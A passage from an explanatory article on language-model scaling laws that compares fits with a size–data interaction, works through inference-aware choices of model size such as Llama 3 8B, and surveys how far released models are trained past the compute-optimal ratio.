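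The additive formula was least accurate for runs in which model size and the amount of data were most out of balance, where its errors reached several percent. In predictions of higher-compute runs at 56 to 158 tokens per parameter from lower-compute ones, its average error was 1.94%, compared with 0.42% for the law with a free γ. But on the largest held-out runs in the published set, the two had almost equal errors, at 2.46% and 2.31%.

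Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, found an even stronger interaction while comparing ordinary transformers with a variant that feeds each token's final state into the next token's input. Their runs covered 12.5 to 1,600 tokens per parameter, including up to four passes over the same text. They write the law with q = 1/γ:

L = E + [(A/N^α)^q + (B/D^β)^q]^(1/q)

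Here α and β are the exponents of the separate terms, so they equal γ times those in the previous equation. The fit gave q of about 3.7. For ordinary transformers alone, the typical error was 0.0070 nats when the terms were added and 0.0019 nats when q was free. For both kinds of model together, adding the terms gave an error about three times as large as leaving q free.

When q is high, the larger of the two terms mostly determines the loss. If the parameter and data terms are equal, unlimited text would remove half of the reducible loss under the additive formula, but only about 17% with q = 3.7, because the model's size would already be limiting the loss.

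Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, allow for the interaction by making both the coefficient and the exponent of the data term depend on model size. They trained about 1,000 models, the source of the 404 published runs above, and fitted a nine-parameter law called Farseer. The fitted data exponent falls from about 0.46 for a model with 100 million parameters to about 0.21 for one with 6.4 billion, so the benefit of extra text runs out sooner for small models. On larger held-out runs, Farseer's average error was 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for the additive formula.

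Videau and colleagues could not reproduce this advantage consistently. When they refitted Farseer with the same procedure they used for the other laws, it often predicted longer training runs less accurately than the additive formula did. They acknowledge that Farseer is hard to fit, but its original fitting method did not give them significantly better results in most tests. Both groups find that the benefit of extra text depends on model size, so they disagree mainly about which equation to use.

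### What the interaction does to the penalty

The interaction increases the predicted penalty for small models. For small size offsets, the additive formula's penalty is about ½αβR(ln s)², where R is the reducible loss at the optimum. Raising the sum to the power γ changes this to ½γαβR(ln s)², but the exponents inside the brackets are also larger. If two fits had the same R and each term fell at the same rate separately, the fit with the interaction would predict a penalty 1/γ times as large, which is an increase when γ is below 1.

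The difference is smaller in practice because fitting the additive law gives different exponents and a different E, which partly compensate. Videau and colleagues fitted both laws to the same runs, so they can be compared directly. The table uses their rounded coefficients at a budget of 10²¹ FLOPs and gives each law's penalty relative to its own optimum.

| Size offset s | SK-Grid, additive (nats) | SK-Grid, free γ (nats) | Ratio on SK-Grid | Ratio on the 404 Farseer runs |
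|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.041 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.066 | 0.160 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 2.2 | 1.4 |

The two laws can give penalties this different even though the losses they predict differ by only a few percent. For models trained on a lot of text, the additive formula tends to predict too high a loss if the model is large and too low a loss if it is small. The penalty is a difference between two losses, so these opposite errors add together.

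The interaction also makes it harder for a small model to match the optimal loss. The earlier formulas for compute overhead and the size floor still apply, because raising both sides of an equation to the same power does not change its solution. The only change is that they use the exponents inside the brackets, which are larger when γ is below 1.

| Runs | γ | α | β | Compute to match at half size | Compute to match at quarter size | Floor (times smaller than N*) |
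|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK-Grid, additive | 1 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 8.8 |
| SK-Grid, free γ | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 1.9 | impossible | 2.9 |
| Farseer, additive | 1 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 16 |
| Farseer, free γ | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 1.3 | 4.7 | 6.5 |
| Busbridge and colleagues | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 1.3 | 11 | 5.1 |
| Huang and colleagues | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 1.4 | 26 | 4.5 |

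In most of these fits, half-size models need fairly little extra compute to match the optimal loss. Quarter-size models need considerably more, and in the SK-Grid fit they could not match it with any amount of text. These results point in the same direction as the warning in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*.

### How far to trust the larger penalties

The strength of the interaction varies between sets of runs. On Hoffmann's original data, Videau and colleagues found γ = 0.77, much closer to additive, and the extra exponent barely improved the predictions. The Chinchilla coefficients may therefore underestimate the penalties by less than the SK-Grid comparison suggests. Training settings could explain part of the variation. Videau and colleagues note that poorly tuned runs can hide or distort the interaction, and they tuned the batch size and learning rate for each model size and token count.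 Huang and colleagues also tuned their runs for each model size and amount of distinct text.

None of these studies establishes how large the penalty is for large, heavily overtrained models. Huang and colleagues tested their law on a model with 778 million parameters, larger than any in the fit, and predicted its losses to within 0.3%. But those runs covered only 12.5 to 100 tokens per parameter. The runs at higher ratios used models of at most 271 million parameters, all of which were included in the fit.

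The irreducible loss, E, is also uncertain. γ and E both affect how quickly the loss curve flattens, so a lower value of one can compensate for a lower value of the other. On the Farseer runs, freeing γ reduced the fitted E from 0.45 to 0.03. In the fit by Huang and colleagues, E fell to the lowest value they allowed, 0.5 nats, and removing that limit lowered it further without improving the fit. On SK-Grid, the penalties predicted with and without a free γ differ more as compute grows, because the reducible loss of compute-optimal models falls as C^−0.10 with a free γ and as C^−0.16 without it.

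The studies also disagree about the optimal ratio, and so about which models count as overtrained. Li and colleagues found that the optimal number of tokens per parameter rises steadily with compute, which they noted matches the high ratios of recent models. Using runs from the same project, Videau and colleagues found that it falls, both with their law and with two estimates that assume no formula. Extrapolated to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, their estimates give 20 to 40 tokens per parameter, while the additive formula fitted to the same runs gives about 380. A model trained on 300 tokens per parameter at that budget could therefore be heavily overtrained by their estimates and slightly undertrained by the additive formula. On SK-Grid, however, their law has the optimal ratio rising with compute.

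## Why a smaller model trained for longer can cost less overall

The penalties in the previous sections include only training compute. A developer also pays to run a model after releasing it, and a smaller model costs less for every token it processes or generates. With enough use, these savings cover the cost of the extra training.

The argument has three premises. The first is that a model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOPs to process each token after training. The second is that demand will be large and that the developer can foresee it when choosing the model's size. The third is that two models with the same loss are equally useful, so users lose nothing by getting the smaller one. None of these is exactly true, and some of the errors overstate the benefit of a smaller model while others understate it.

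### The cheapest model for a given loss

Hoffmann and colleagues fixed the training budget and looked for the lowest loss. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, a team at Databricks MosaicML instead fixed the loss and looked for the model that reaches it with the least total compute. Total compute is 6ND + 2NT, where T is the number of prompt and answer tokens served over the model's whole period of use. Serving a token takes a third as much compute as training on one because it needs no backward pass.

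The solution follows from comparing two small changes. Let P = A/N^α and Q = B/D^β be the parameter and data terms of any model, compute-optimal or not. Adding 1% more parameters lowers the loss by 1% of αP and raises the whole cost, 6ND + 2NT, by 1%. Adding 1% more training tokens lowers the loss by 1% of βQ and raises only the training cost, 6ND, by 1%. At the cheapest point both changes buy the same reduction in loss per FLOP, so

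αP / βQ = (6ND + 2NT) / 6ND = 1 + T/(3D)

When T is zero, this is the ordinary compute-optimal condition, αP = βQ. As T grows, the optimal model has fewer parameters and trains on more text, so its parameter term is larger and its data term is smaller. The MosaicML team proved that the equations have no general closed-form solution when T is above zero, and solved them numerically.

"Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal" uses the original Chinchilla coefficients to calculate how much compute a smaller model can save. If a developer wants the loss of a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 10 trillion tokens, training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much text cuts total compute for training and inference by 28%. The best size changes little when expected demand is low. For a developer who wants the loss of a compute-optimal 7-billion-parameter model and expects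 to serve 100 billion tokens, it is 6 billion parameters.

### Llama 3 8B as an example

Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter. The corrected Chinchilla coefficients predict the same loss for a compute-optimal model with 34 billion parameters trained on 0.64 trillion tokens, which would need about 18% as much training compute. The coefficients come from DeepMind's data and tokenizer, so the comparison is only a rough guide to Meta's models.

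*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) gives a general formula for the break-even point, the extra training compute divided by the compute saved per served token. Here the smaller model takes 5.9 × 10²³ more FLOPs to train and saves 5.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs per served token, so it breaks even after about 11 trillion served tokens.

The table shows the way to reach this loss with the least total compute at several levels of demand. Total compute includes both training and serving, in units of 10²³ FLOPs.

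| Served tokens | Cheapest model | Its training tokens | Its total compute | Total for 34B on 0.64T | Total for 8B on 15T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34B | 0.64T | 1.3 | 1.3 | 7.2 |
| 2T | 20B | 1.2T | 2.2 | 2.6 | 7.5 |
| 6T | 15B | 2.0T | 3.7 | 5.5 | 8.2 |
| 11T | 13B | 2.8T | 5.2 | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| 43T | 10B | 5.9T | 12 | 30 | 14 |
| 190T | 8B | 15T | 38 | 130 | 38 |

At 11 trillion served tokens, where the 8-billion-parameter model breaks even, a 13-billion-parameter model would need about 43% less total compute than either of the other two. Llama 3 8B becomes the most compute-efficient option only near 190 trillion served tokens, but at 43 trillion it uses just 16% more compute than the most efficient model.

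The break-even point depends less on the coefficients than the optimum does. With the original coefficients used in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Llama 3 8B matches a 30-billion-parameter model trained on 1.56 trillion tokens. The break-even point is then about 10 trillion served tokens, but the optimum falls to 88 trillion. A strong interaction between model size and data would change the example more. In the SK-Grid fit of Videau and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter model could not match a compute-optimal model of more than about 23 billion parameters, no matter how long it trained.

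### Evidence from very long training runs

By the formula, heavily used models should be trained on hundreds or thousands of tokens per parameter. To check whether models still improve at such ratios, the MosaicML team trained 47 transformers, from 150 million to 6 billion parameters, on web text and code without repeating any data. The ratios ranged from 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, but only the 150-million-parameter size was trained beyond 1,000, and the largest size was trained only at 20.

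Loss kept falling at every model size, and average benchmark scores rose as it fell. The team took this as evidence against de Vries's critical model size, which they understood as a hard minimum. But models below such a minimum would also keep improving with more text, so the runs cannot show whether one exists.

The team also fitted the loss formula several times, each time adding runs with higher token-to-parameter ratios. The last column below shows each fit's prediction of how much the loss of a one-billion-parameter model would fall if its training text grew from 100 to 1,000 tokens per parameter.

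| Runs included | α | β | E | Predicted fall in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 tokens per parameter | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Up to 250 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.21 |
| Up to 500 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| All runs | 0.18 | 0.24 | 1.45 | 0.14 |

The fit to ordinary ratios predicts almost twice the benefit that the full fit does, which is why the team warned about extrapolating to very long runs. None of the fits described the longest runs of the 150-million-parameter model well, and the team concluded that the formula was not flexible enough to cover both small and large models. Later studies found an interaction between model size and the amount of data, which probably explains the poor fit.

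Even so, the full fit implies that a quarter-size model needs only about 1.8 times the optimal compute to match the optimal loss, compared with 4.5 times under the corrected Chinchilla coefficients. The lower figure deserves little weight, though, because the estimates shift so much as runs are added.

### Uncertain demand

Developers have to choose a model's size before they know how much it will be used. Zhao and Ren point out that total cost rises linearly with the number of tokens served, so a developer who cares only about average cost can put expected demand into the formula. The chance that a smaller model trained for longer saves anything depends instead on how likely demand is to exceed the break-even point.

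Suppose a model has a 10% chance of serving 200 trillion tokens and a 90% chance of serving one trillion. Expected demand is about 21 trillion tokens, which is above the break-even point for Llama 3 8B. Llama 3 8B would therefore cost less on average to train and serve than the 34-billion-parameter model, but there is a 90% chance that it would cost more. A model with about 11.5 billion parameters would have the lowest expected cost.

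Developers also sometimes discard a finished model because a competitor has released a better one. The chip designer Reiner Pope said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2026 that developers should therefore lower their estimates of future use, which favours a somewhat larger model trained for less time.

Total demand is large enough to justify overtraining. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, cites 1.2 billion tokens per second across Google's services. At that rate, those services would handle 11 trillion tokens in less than three hours and 190 trillion in less than two days. However, Google's total covers many models, and any one of them may handle far fewer tokens.

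The argument is less straightforward for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the developer pays for training but whoever runs a copy pays for serving it. Meta, for example, recovers the extra cost of training Llama 3 8B only indirectly, if cheaper serving leads more people to use the model.

### What a served token really costs

A model first processes the whole prompt in parallel, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. It then generates the answer one token at a time. For each token, the chip must read from memory the model's weights (its parameters) and the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for every earlier token in the conversation. Epoch AI calculates that computing speed usually limits the first stage and memory bandwidth the second. The estimate of 2N FLOPs per token doesn't include the time these memory reads take.

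When a chip serves few users at once, small models save more money than expected from FLOPs alone. In its cost estimates, the MosaicML team assumed that chips reach 50% of their peak speed in training and when reading prompts, but only 1% when generating text. The team also assumed cheaper chips and 8-bit arithmetic for serving. A generated token then costs about six times as much as a training token, though it takes only a third as many FLOPs.

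This changes their recommendations considerably. For a model that must match the loss of a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model and serve 5 trillion tokens, minimising FLOPs gives 16.4 billion parameters and a saving of 16%. Minimising dollars gives 8.6 billion parameters, 12.1 trillion training tokens and a saving of 58%. Under the same assumptions, the break-even point for Llama 3 8B falls from 11 trillion to about 0.8 trillion served tokens, and the optimum falls from 190 trillion to about 14 trillion.

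A speed of 1% is typical of small batches. Large providers process many users' requests together, so the chips read the weights once for the whole batch. Epoch AI modelled this for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. With prompts of 8,000 tokens, the rack's total output kept rising until it served about 870 users at once. But each user has a separate KV cache, so larger batches do not reduce the amount of cache the chips must read per user.

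The cache shrinks much more slowly than the model. *Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that doubling the number of parameters multiplies the cache size by only 1.27 in the Llama 3 family and 1.18 in the Qwen3 family. At the Llama 3 rate, a 34-billion-parameter model's cache is about 1.6 times as large as an 8-billion-parameter model's. If reading the cache accounts for most of the serving cost, the smaller model saves about 40% per token, compared with 76% when the saving is calculated from FLOPs.

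Long contexts make this problem worse. Epoch AI estimates that all the Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens per second with Kimi K2.6 if prompts had 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million if they had 128,000. Each generated token takes 40 times as much chip time with the longer prompts, even though the model has the same number of parameters. Small models therefore save proportionally less on long-context work, such as running AI agents, than on short conversations.

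Memory can also rule out a larger model. At four bits per parameter, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 4 GB and those of a 34-billion-parameter model 17 GB. A phone or laptop with 8 GB of memory can hold only the smaller model, so the larger one's lower training cost is irrelevant. Very small models save less memory than their weights suggest, because the cache takes up memory too. Sadhukhan and colleagues note that Qwen3-0.6B has 1.2 GB of weights but needs 3.5 GB of cache for a context of 32,000 tokens.

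Smaller models also respond faster. With a single user, generating each token takes at least as long as reading the weights from memory. If memory delivers 100 GB per second, the 8-billion-parameter model can generate at most 25 tokens per second and the 34-billion-parameter one about 6. The MosaicML team left latency out of their cost formula but noted that lower latency could make the smaller of two equally good models more popular.

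### Whether equal loss means equal usefulness

In the MosaicML runs, average scores across a collection of benchmarks followed loss closely, which supports using loss as a stand-in for usefulness, at least before fine-tuning. Scores for individual categories were noisier because many of the small models did little better than chance.

Pretraining loss is less closely related to performance after fine-tuning. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares versions of a one-billion-parameter model, all trained on 140 tokens per parameter, with different amounts of *weight decay*. This setting keeps parameters small during training. Raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 increased the loss from 2.609 to 2.706 nats, yet the model did noticeably better on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. The increase in loss is about as large as that from using a model 20 times too small for Chinchilla's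 compute budget.

*EvoLM* (2025) describes models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters trained on up to 320 billion tokens. Benchmark scores improved with more training, but the gains shrank rapidly beyond 80 to 160 tokens per parameter. After further training for particular tasks, models with more pretraining sometimes scored lower.

These results show that a developer should not choose between models by pretraining loss alone, but they do not show that a small overtrained model is generally less capable than a larger one with the same loss. Testing this second claim would require fine-tuning models of different sizes, matched in pretraining loss, in the same way.

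### Dividing compute between training and serving

The same reasoning applies to a developer's whole compute budget. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that developers should spend comparable amounts on each. Suppose a developer spends 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on serving, and that ten times more training compute would let it serve equally good answers with a tenth of the compute. Spending 10 units on each would then reduce the total from 101 units to 20.

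Extra training compute need not reduce serving compute by the same factor. If raising training compute by x orders of magnitude lowers serving compute by y orders of magnitude, total compute is lowest when training takes a fraction y/(x + y) of it. For instance, if a tenfold increase in training compute cuts serving compute a hundredfold, two thirds of the total should go to training. At this optimum, training and serving compute differ by more than a factor of ten only if x and y do too.

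For overtraining, this rule gives the same answer as the MosaicML condition. At a fixed loss, reducing serving compute by 1% takes about (αP/βQ − 1)% more training compute. Where total compute is lowest, that percentage equals the ratio of serving compute to training compute. At the loss of Llama 3 8B, serving and training use equal compute when the optimal model has about 15 billion parameters and serves 6 trillion tokens. At 8 billion parameters, reducing serving compute by another 1% takes 4.2% more training compute, so this size is optimal only if serving uses 4.2 times as much compute as training.

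Epoch AI also warns that these trades have a limit. In its table, overtraining is useful up to about 16 times more training compute, in return for 5 times less serving compute. The corrected coefficients give a similar figure of 14 times the training compute for a model a fifth of the optimal size.

Reinforcement learning is another reason to choose a small model. In this later stage of training, the model generates many attempts at a task, and the developer reinforces the successful ones. Pope estimates that this takes 2 to 6 FLOPs per parameter for each generated token, depending on how many attempts the developer also trains on. Generating text token by token is slow, and Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5 to 20% of peak speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15 to 35% in pretraining. The developer can plan this use of the model in advance, unlike use by the public.

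Pope guessed how far current leading models are overtrained by assuming that pretraining, reinforcement learning and serving cost about the same. He also assumed that a model serves 50 million tokens per second for two months, or roughly 200 trillion tokens in total. After allowing for less efficient use of hardware in serving, this implies roughly 200 trillion pretraining tokens. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, that is about 100 times the Chinchilla recommendation of 2 trillion.

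With the corrected coefficients and Pope's figures for demand, model size and hardware use, the cheapest plan has about 76 trillion pretraining tokens, or 97 trillion if reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining. That is 40 to 50 times the Chinchilla recommendation, but lower than the estimate from equal spending. Equal spending gives too high a figure because, at these ratios, saving 1% of serving compute takes about 3% more pretraining. Both the equal-spending estimate and the lower one rely on guesses about demand and model size, and the lower one also extrapolates the loss formula far beyond the training runs used to fit it.

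### Repeated sampling

The calculations so far assume that a model answers each question once. If it can try several times, a small model has another advantage, because it can make more attempts with the same compute. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. A model that succeeds 10% of the time on a question has a 94% chance of at least one success in 27 attempts, while one that succeeds 30% of the time has a 51% chance in two attempts.

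Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, included the number of attempts when choosing a model's size. They call the results train-to-test scaling laws. The first version adds a term to the loss formula:

L(N, D, k) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^δ

The loss here is the negative logarithm of pass@k, averaged over questions. It includes three terms, P, Q and S, which shrink as model size N, training text D and the number of attempts k grow, with exponents α, β and δ respectively. The compute budget is 6ND for training and 2Nk for answering. With both budgets fixed, halving the model's size doubles the training text and the number of attempts, which raises P but lowers Q and S. The best size therefore satisfies αP = βQ + δS, whereas without S it would satisfy αP = βQ. Since δS is positive, including it always makes the best model smaller and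 increases the amount of text it is trained on.

The second version predicts accuracy directly. Roberts and colleagues model the whole spread of success rates across questions, because questions differ in difficulty and a model's average success rate is not enough to calculate pass@k. Zhao and Ren illustrate this with a model that always solves half the questions and never solves the rest. With two attempts, it still solves only half, whereas a 50% success rate on every question would give 75%.

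They fitted both versions to 106 checkpoints with 5 to 901 million parameters, trained on roughly 50 million to 120 billion tokens of RefinedWeb. Most came from the experiments of Porian and colleagues, and they trained 21 more at high ratios. To test the laws, they fitted them without the 21 new models and predicted those models' results. The average error was 2.8% for the loss version and 8.4% for the accuracy version, and both predicted somewhat better performance than the models achieved.

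They also compared the best overtrained model with the best conventionally trained one on eight tasks. Every model had the same training budget, 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and the same compute budget for answering. The table shows four of the tasks and the number of attempts each model's size allows.

| Task | Overtrained model | Attempts | Pass@k | Conventional model | Attempts | Pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
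| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 37M | 27 | 49.9% | 455M | 2.2 | 27.3% |
| Simple arithmetic reasoning | 37M | 27 | 57.9% | 901M | 1.1 | 18.4% |
| SciQ (science questions) | 37M | 27 | 1.2% | 611M | 1.6 | 0.22% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 149M | 6.7 | 0.14% | 611M | 1.6 | 0.07% |

The overtrained model did better on all eight tasks. It also did better on the three tasks where the team fine-tuned the models, although the best ratio was somewhat lower there. On SciQ, training on the answers alone narrowed the gap to 66.8% for the overtrained model and 57.6% for the other.

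These results are weak evidence about large models. The largest model tested has fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were chosen to be easy enough for models of this size. Even so, some of the winning scores are close to zero. In five of the eight comparisons, the conventional model was the 901-million-parameter one, which at this budget trains on only about five tokens per parameter and gets a single attempt. A model with a better balance of parameters and training tokens might have narrowed the gap on some tasks.

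Pass@k also assumes that someone can recognise the correct answer among the attempts. Automatic tests can often do this for code, but many questions have no such check. Zhao and Ren give an example in which the selection method picks a correct answer 88% of the time when the attempts include one. Accuracy then cannot exceed 88%, however many attempts the model makes.

Checking answers also takes compute, and a small model produces more answers to check. On LAMBADA, if checking one answer took as much compute as generating one with the 455-million-parameter model, the small model's 27 attempts would use about seven times as much compute in total as the larger model's two. According to Epoch AI's table of trade-offs, repeated sampling can replace up to three orders of magnitude of training compute when checking takes little compute, but at most about one when checking takes a lot.

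The budget of 2Nk leaves out reads from the KV cache, and including them can reverse the advantage of small models. Sadhukhan and colleagues tested Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics problems, counting a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. Measured by FLOPs alone, sampling many times from small models was the most efficient way to reach high accuracy. Once they included memory access, a 14-billion-parameter model with fewer attempts was more efficient. Below that size, extra compute was better used for a larger model than for more attempts. In a second model family, the threshold was 7 billion parameters.

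They compared finished models, so their experiment does not show how long a developer should train a model of a given size. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) bears more directly on that question, using chess models of ten sizes trained on about 200 million to 52 billion tokens. At every size, longer pretraining kept improving results on chess puzzles, both with one attempt and with 16.

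## How far released models are trained past the optimum

Most developers who publish their figures now train well past the compute-optimal point, especially with small models. The broadest evidence is an appendix to Huang and colleagues' study of latent feedback, which collects parameter and token counts for 257 base models (models before fine-tuning). Among dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, the median was about 6,800 tokens per parameter below 1 billion parameters, 1,040 from 1 to 10 billion, and 210 from 10 to 100 billion. Mixture-of-experts models use only a small part of their parameters, called the active parameters, for each token. Their median was 1,640 tokens per active parameter.

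The table converts the dense medians into size offsets. It takes 20 tokens per parameter as the optimum and uses the corrected Chinchilla exponents.

| Dense models | Median tokens per parameter | Multiple of the optimum | Size offset s | Compute an optimal model needs for the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1B | 6,800 | 340 | 18 | 8% |
| 1B to 10B | 1,040 | 52 | 7.2 | 28% |
| 10B to 100B | 210 | 10.5 | 3.2 | 62% |

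The last column depends heavily on the assumptions. For the median model with 1 to 10 billion parameters, the figure is 18% if the optimum is 10 tokens per parameter and 41% if the optimum is 40. If model size and data interact as strongly as in the SK-Grid fit of Videau and colleagues, a size offset of 7.2 gives about 11%.

### What the survey leaves out

Huang and colleagues checked each model against its source, and their only stated condition for including a model is that its report gives both counts. They do not list the 257 models, so readers cannot tell how many belong to the same family. A developer that releases six sizes may well account for six entries, even if few people use them. The reports cited for their chart run from Pythia and Llama 2 in 2023 to MiniMax-M2 in 2026, so the medians combine training practices from several years.

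Current ratios are probably higher. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of training data to active parameters in open-weight models grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022 to August 2025. Some of this growth may come from the spread of mixture-of-experts models, whose active parameters are a fraction of the total.

The survey also leaves out most models from closed laboratories, which rarely publish parameter or training token counts. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which tested Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, notes that the parameter counts of such models are not public. Open weights reveal the number of parameters but not the number of training tokens. xAI released the weights of Grok-1, but Tramel (2026), in *synthetic pretraining tracker*, lists its training tokens as undisclosed. Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, a table of published and estimated counts,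 gives 6.2 trillion tokens for Grok-1 and marks the figure as speculative. The only estimates for the leading closed models are indirect, such as Pope's guess of 100 times the Chinchilla recommendation.

### Ratios of well-known models

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175B | 0.3T | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70B | 1.4T | 20 |
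| LLaMA 7B | 2023 | 6.7B | 1.0T | 149 |
| LLaMA 65B | 2023 | 65.2B | 1.4T | 21 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 7B | 2T | 286 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | 70B | 2T | 29 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8B | 15T | 1,875 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 70B | 15T | 214 |
| Llama 3 405B | 2024 | 405B | 15.6T | 39 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2024 | 73B | 18T | 248 |
| Olmicro 275M | 2026 | 0.275B | 0.62T | 2,265 |
| Olmicro 2.7B | 2026 | 2.7B | 5.27T | 1,952 |

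Training practice did not change immediately after Hoffmann and colleagues published their results. BLOOM-176B and GLM-130B came out a few months later, in the summer of 2022, and Epoch AI's table lists them at two and three training tokens per parameter, respectively.

Meta deliberately trained its first LLaMA models past the Chinchilla ratio. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) argued in *LLaMA* that for a given level of performance, the best model is the one that runs fastest, even if a larger one would take less compute to train. The Chinchilla paper recommended about 200 billion tokens for a 10-billion-parameter model, but the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model was still improving after a trillion. The 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks with about a quarter of the training compute.

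The number of tokens per parameter is easy to confuse with the multiple of the optimal ratio. Llama 2 7B trained on about 290 tokens per parameter, roughly 14 times the rule of thumb, but Roberts and colleagues write that it trained at about 290 times the recommended ratio. They make the same mistake with Google's Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 9B, which trained on 857 and 889 tokens per parameter, or 43 and 44 times the rule of thumb.

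Olmicro is a family of five models that the research institute Ai2 released on 30 November 2026 for studying how language models learn. *Introducing Olmicro* describes pretraining runs of 423 billion to 5.07 trillion tokens, followed by two more stages of 100 billion tokens each. The table above includes all three stages.

### Why the ratio falls with size

In most families, larger models have much lower ratios of tokens to parameters because developers reuse one text collection for every size. Meta trained both Llama 3 8B and 70B on about 15 trillion tokens, so the 70B model's ratio is almost nine times lower. Alibaba describes a single collection of up to 18 trillion tokens for all its Qwen2.5 models. Some developers give their larger models a little more text, but not nearly enough to keep the ratio constant. Ai2's *OLMo 2*, for example, lists up to 5 trillion tokens for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter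 models and up to 6 trillion for the 32-billion-parameter one.

Keeping the ratio of tokens to parameters constant as models grow would soon use up the available text. At the ratio of Llama 3 8B, the 405-billion-parameter model would have needed about 760 trillion tokens, about 50 times Meta's collection. Olmicro runs into the same limit at a much smaller scale. Ai2 pretrained every size on 2,000 tokens per parameter, not counting the embedding parameters, which represent the tokens in the vocabulary. According to PyTorchKR's *Olmicro* (2026), a summary of the technical report, the pretraining collection holds about 6 trillion tokens, which limits models at this ratio to about 3 billion parameters.

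The largest model also takes most of a family's training compute, so an inefficient size wastes the most compute there. By the 6ND estimate, Llama 3 8B used about 2% as much compute as the 405-billion-parameter model, and Llama 3 70B about 17%. Meta's researchers therefore chose an approximately compute-optimal size for their largest model. They deliberately overtrained the two smaller ones, and report in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* that these outperform compute-optimal models with the same inference budget.

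Practical limits also determine the sizes of smaller models before any scaling law is applied. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) cites the memory of available chips, ease of deployment and what customers will adopt. It adds that compute budgets are often flexible, since a developer can train a small model for longer.

### What the ratio does not show

Two models with the same number of training tokens per parameter can differ in the amount of distinct text in their training data, the sources of that text and the number of parameters used to process each token.

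Training token counts include repeated text. In LLaMA's longer runs, the model saw Wikipedia 2.45 times and the book collection 2.23 times, but only 64% of the code. Repetition added little to the total because most of the text came from web pages that the model saw about once. Repetition also cannot explain the high ratios in the survey. Even if the median model of 1 to 10 billion parameters had seen all its text four times, it would have trained on 260 distinct tokens per parameter.

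Distillation is a larger complication. A small model that learns from a larger one benefits from the larger model's training compute, but neither the small model's ratio nor its own compute includes it. According to PyTorchKR, the Olmicro report says that small models in the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families learned this way, and that this makes comparisons between sizes harder to interpret. Both families are among the sources for the chart by Huang and colleagues. Meta also used its 405-billion-parameter model to improve the smaller Llama 3 models after pretraining. The practice may be common among closed models too. According to Epoch AI's *frontier language models have become much smaller*, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably distilled from larger models.

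The order of the training text also matters. Developers often save their best data for the end of training, when they lower the learning rate towards zero, a step called annealing. In one experiment, Meta's researchers annealed Llama 3 8B on the training questions of two mathematics benchmarks. Its scores on held-out questions improved by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on the harder MATH, while the 405-billion-parameter model gained almost nothing. A small amount of text at the end can therefore raise a small model's scores without much change in its ratio of training tokens to parameters. For the models they released, the researchers kept the training sets of common benchmarks out of the annealing data.

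Olmicro's later training stages, which use carefully chosen text, make up 32% of all training tokens for the smallest model but 4% for the largest. Differences in benchmark scores between the model sizes may therefore be partly due to the different shares of this text.

Mixture-of-experts models have two ratios, which can be far apart:

| Model | Training tokens | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
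|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBRX | 12T | 132B | 36B | 91 | 333 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8T | 671B | 37B | 22 | 400 |
| Kimi K2 | 15.5T | 1,000B | 32B | 15.5 | 484 |

DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 are close to Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter when all parameters are counted, but have 20 to 24 times that ratio when only active parameters are counted. Active parameters determine the compute per token, but the remaining parameters also store what the model has learned, so neither ratio can be compared directly with a dense model's. The two ratios differ even more in some recent models. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) describes a model with 594 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active, so its ratios differ by a factor of 35.

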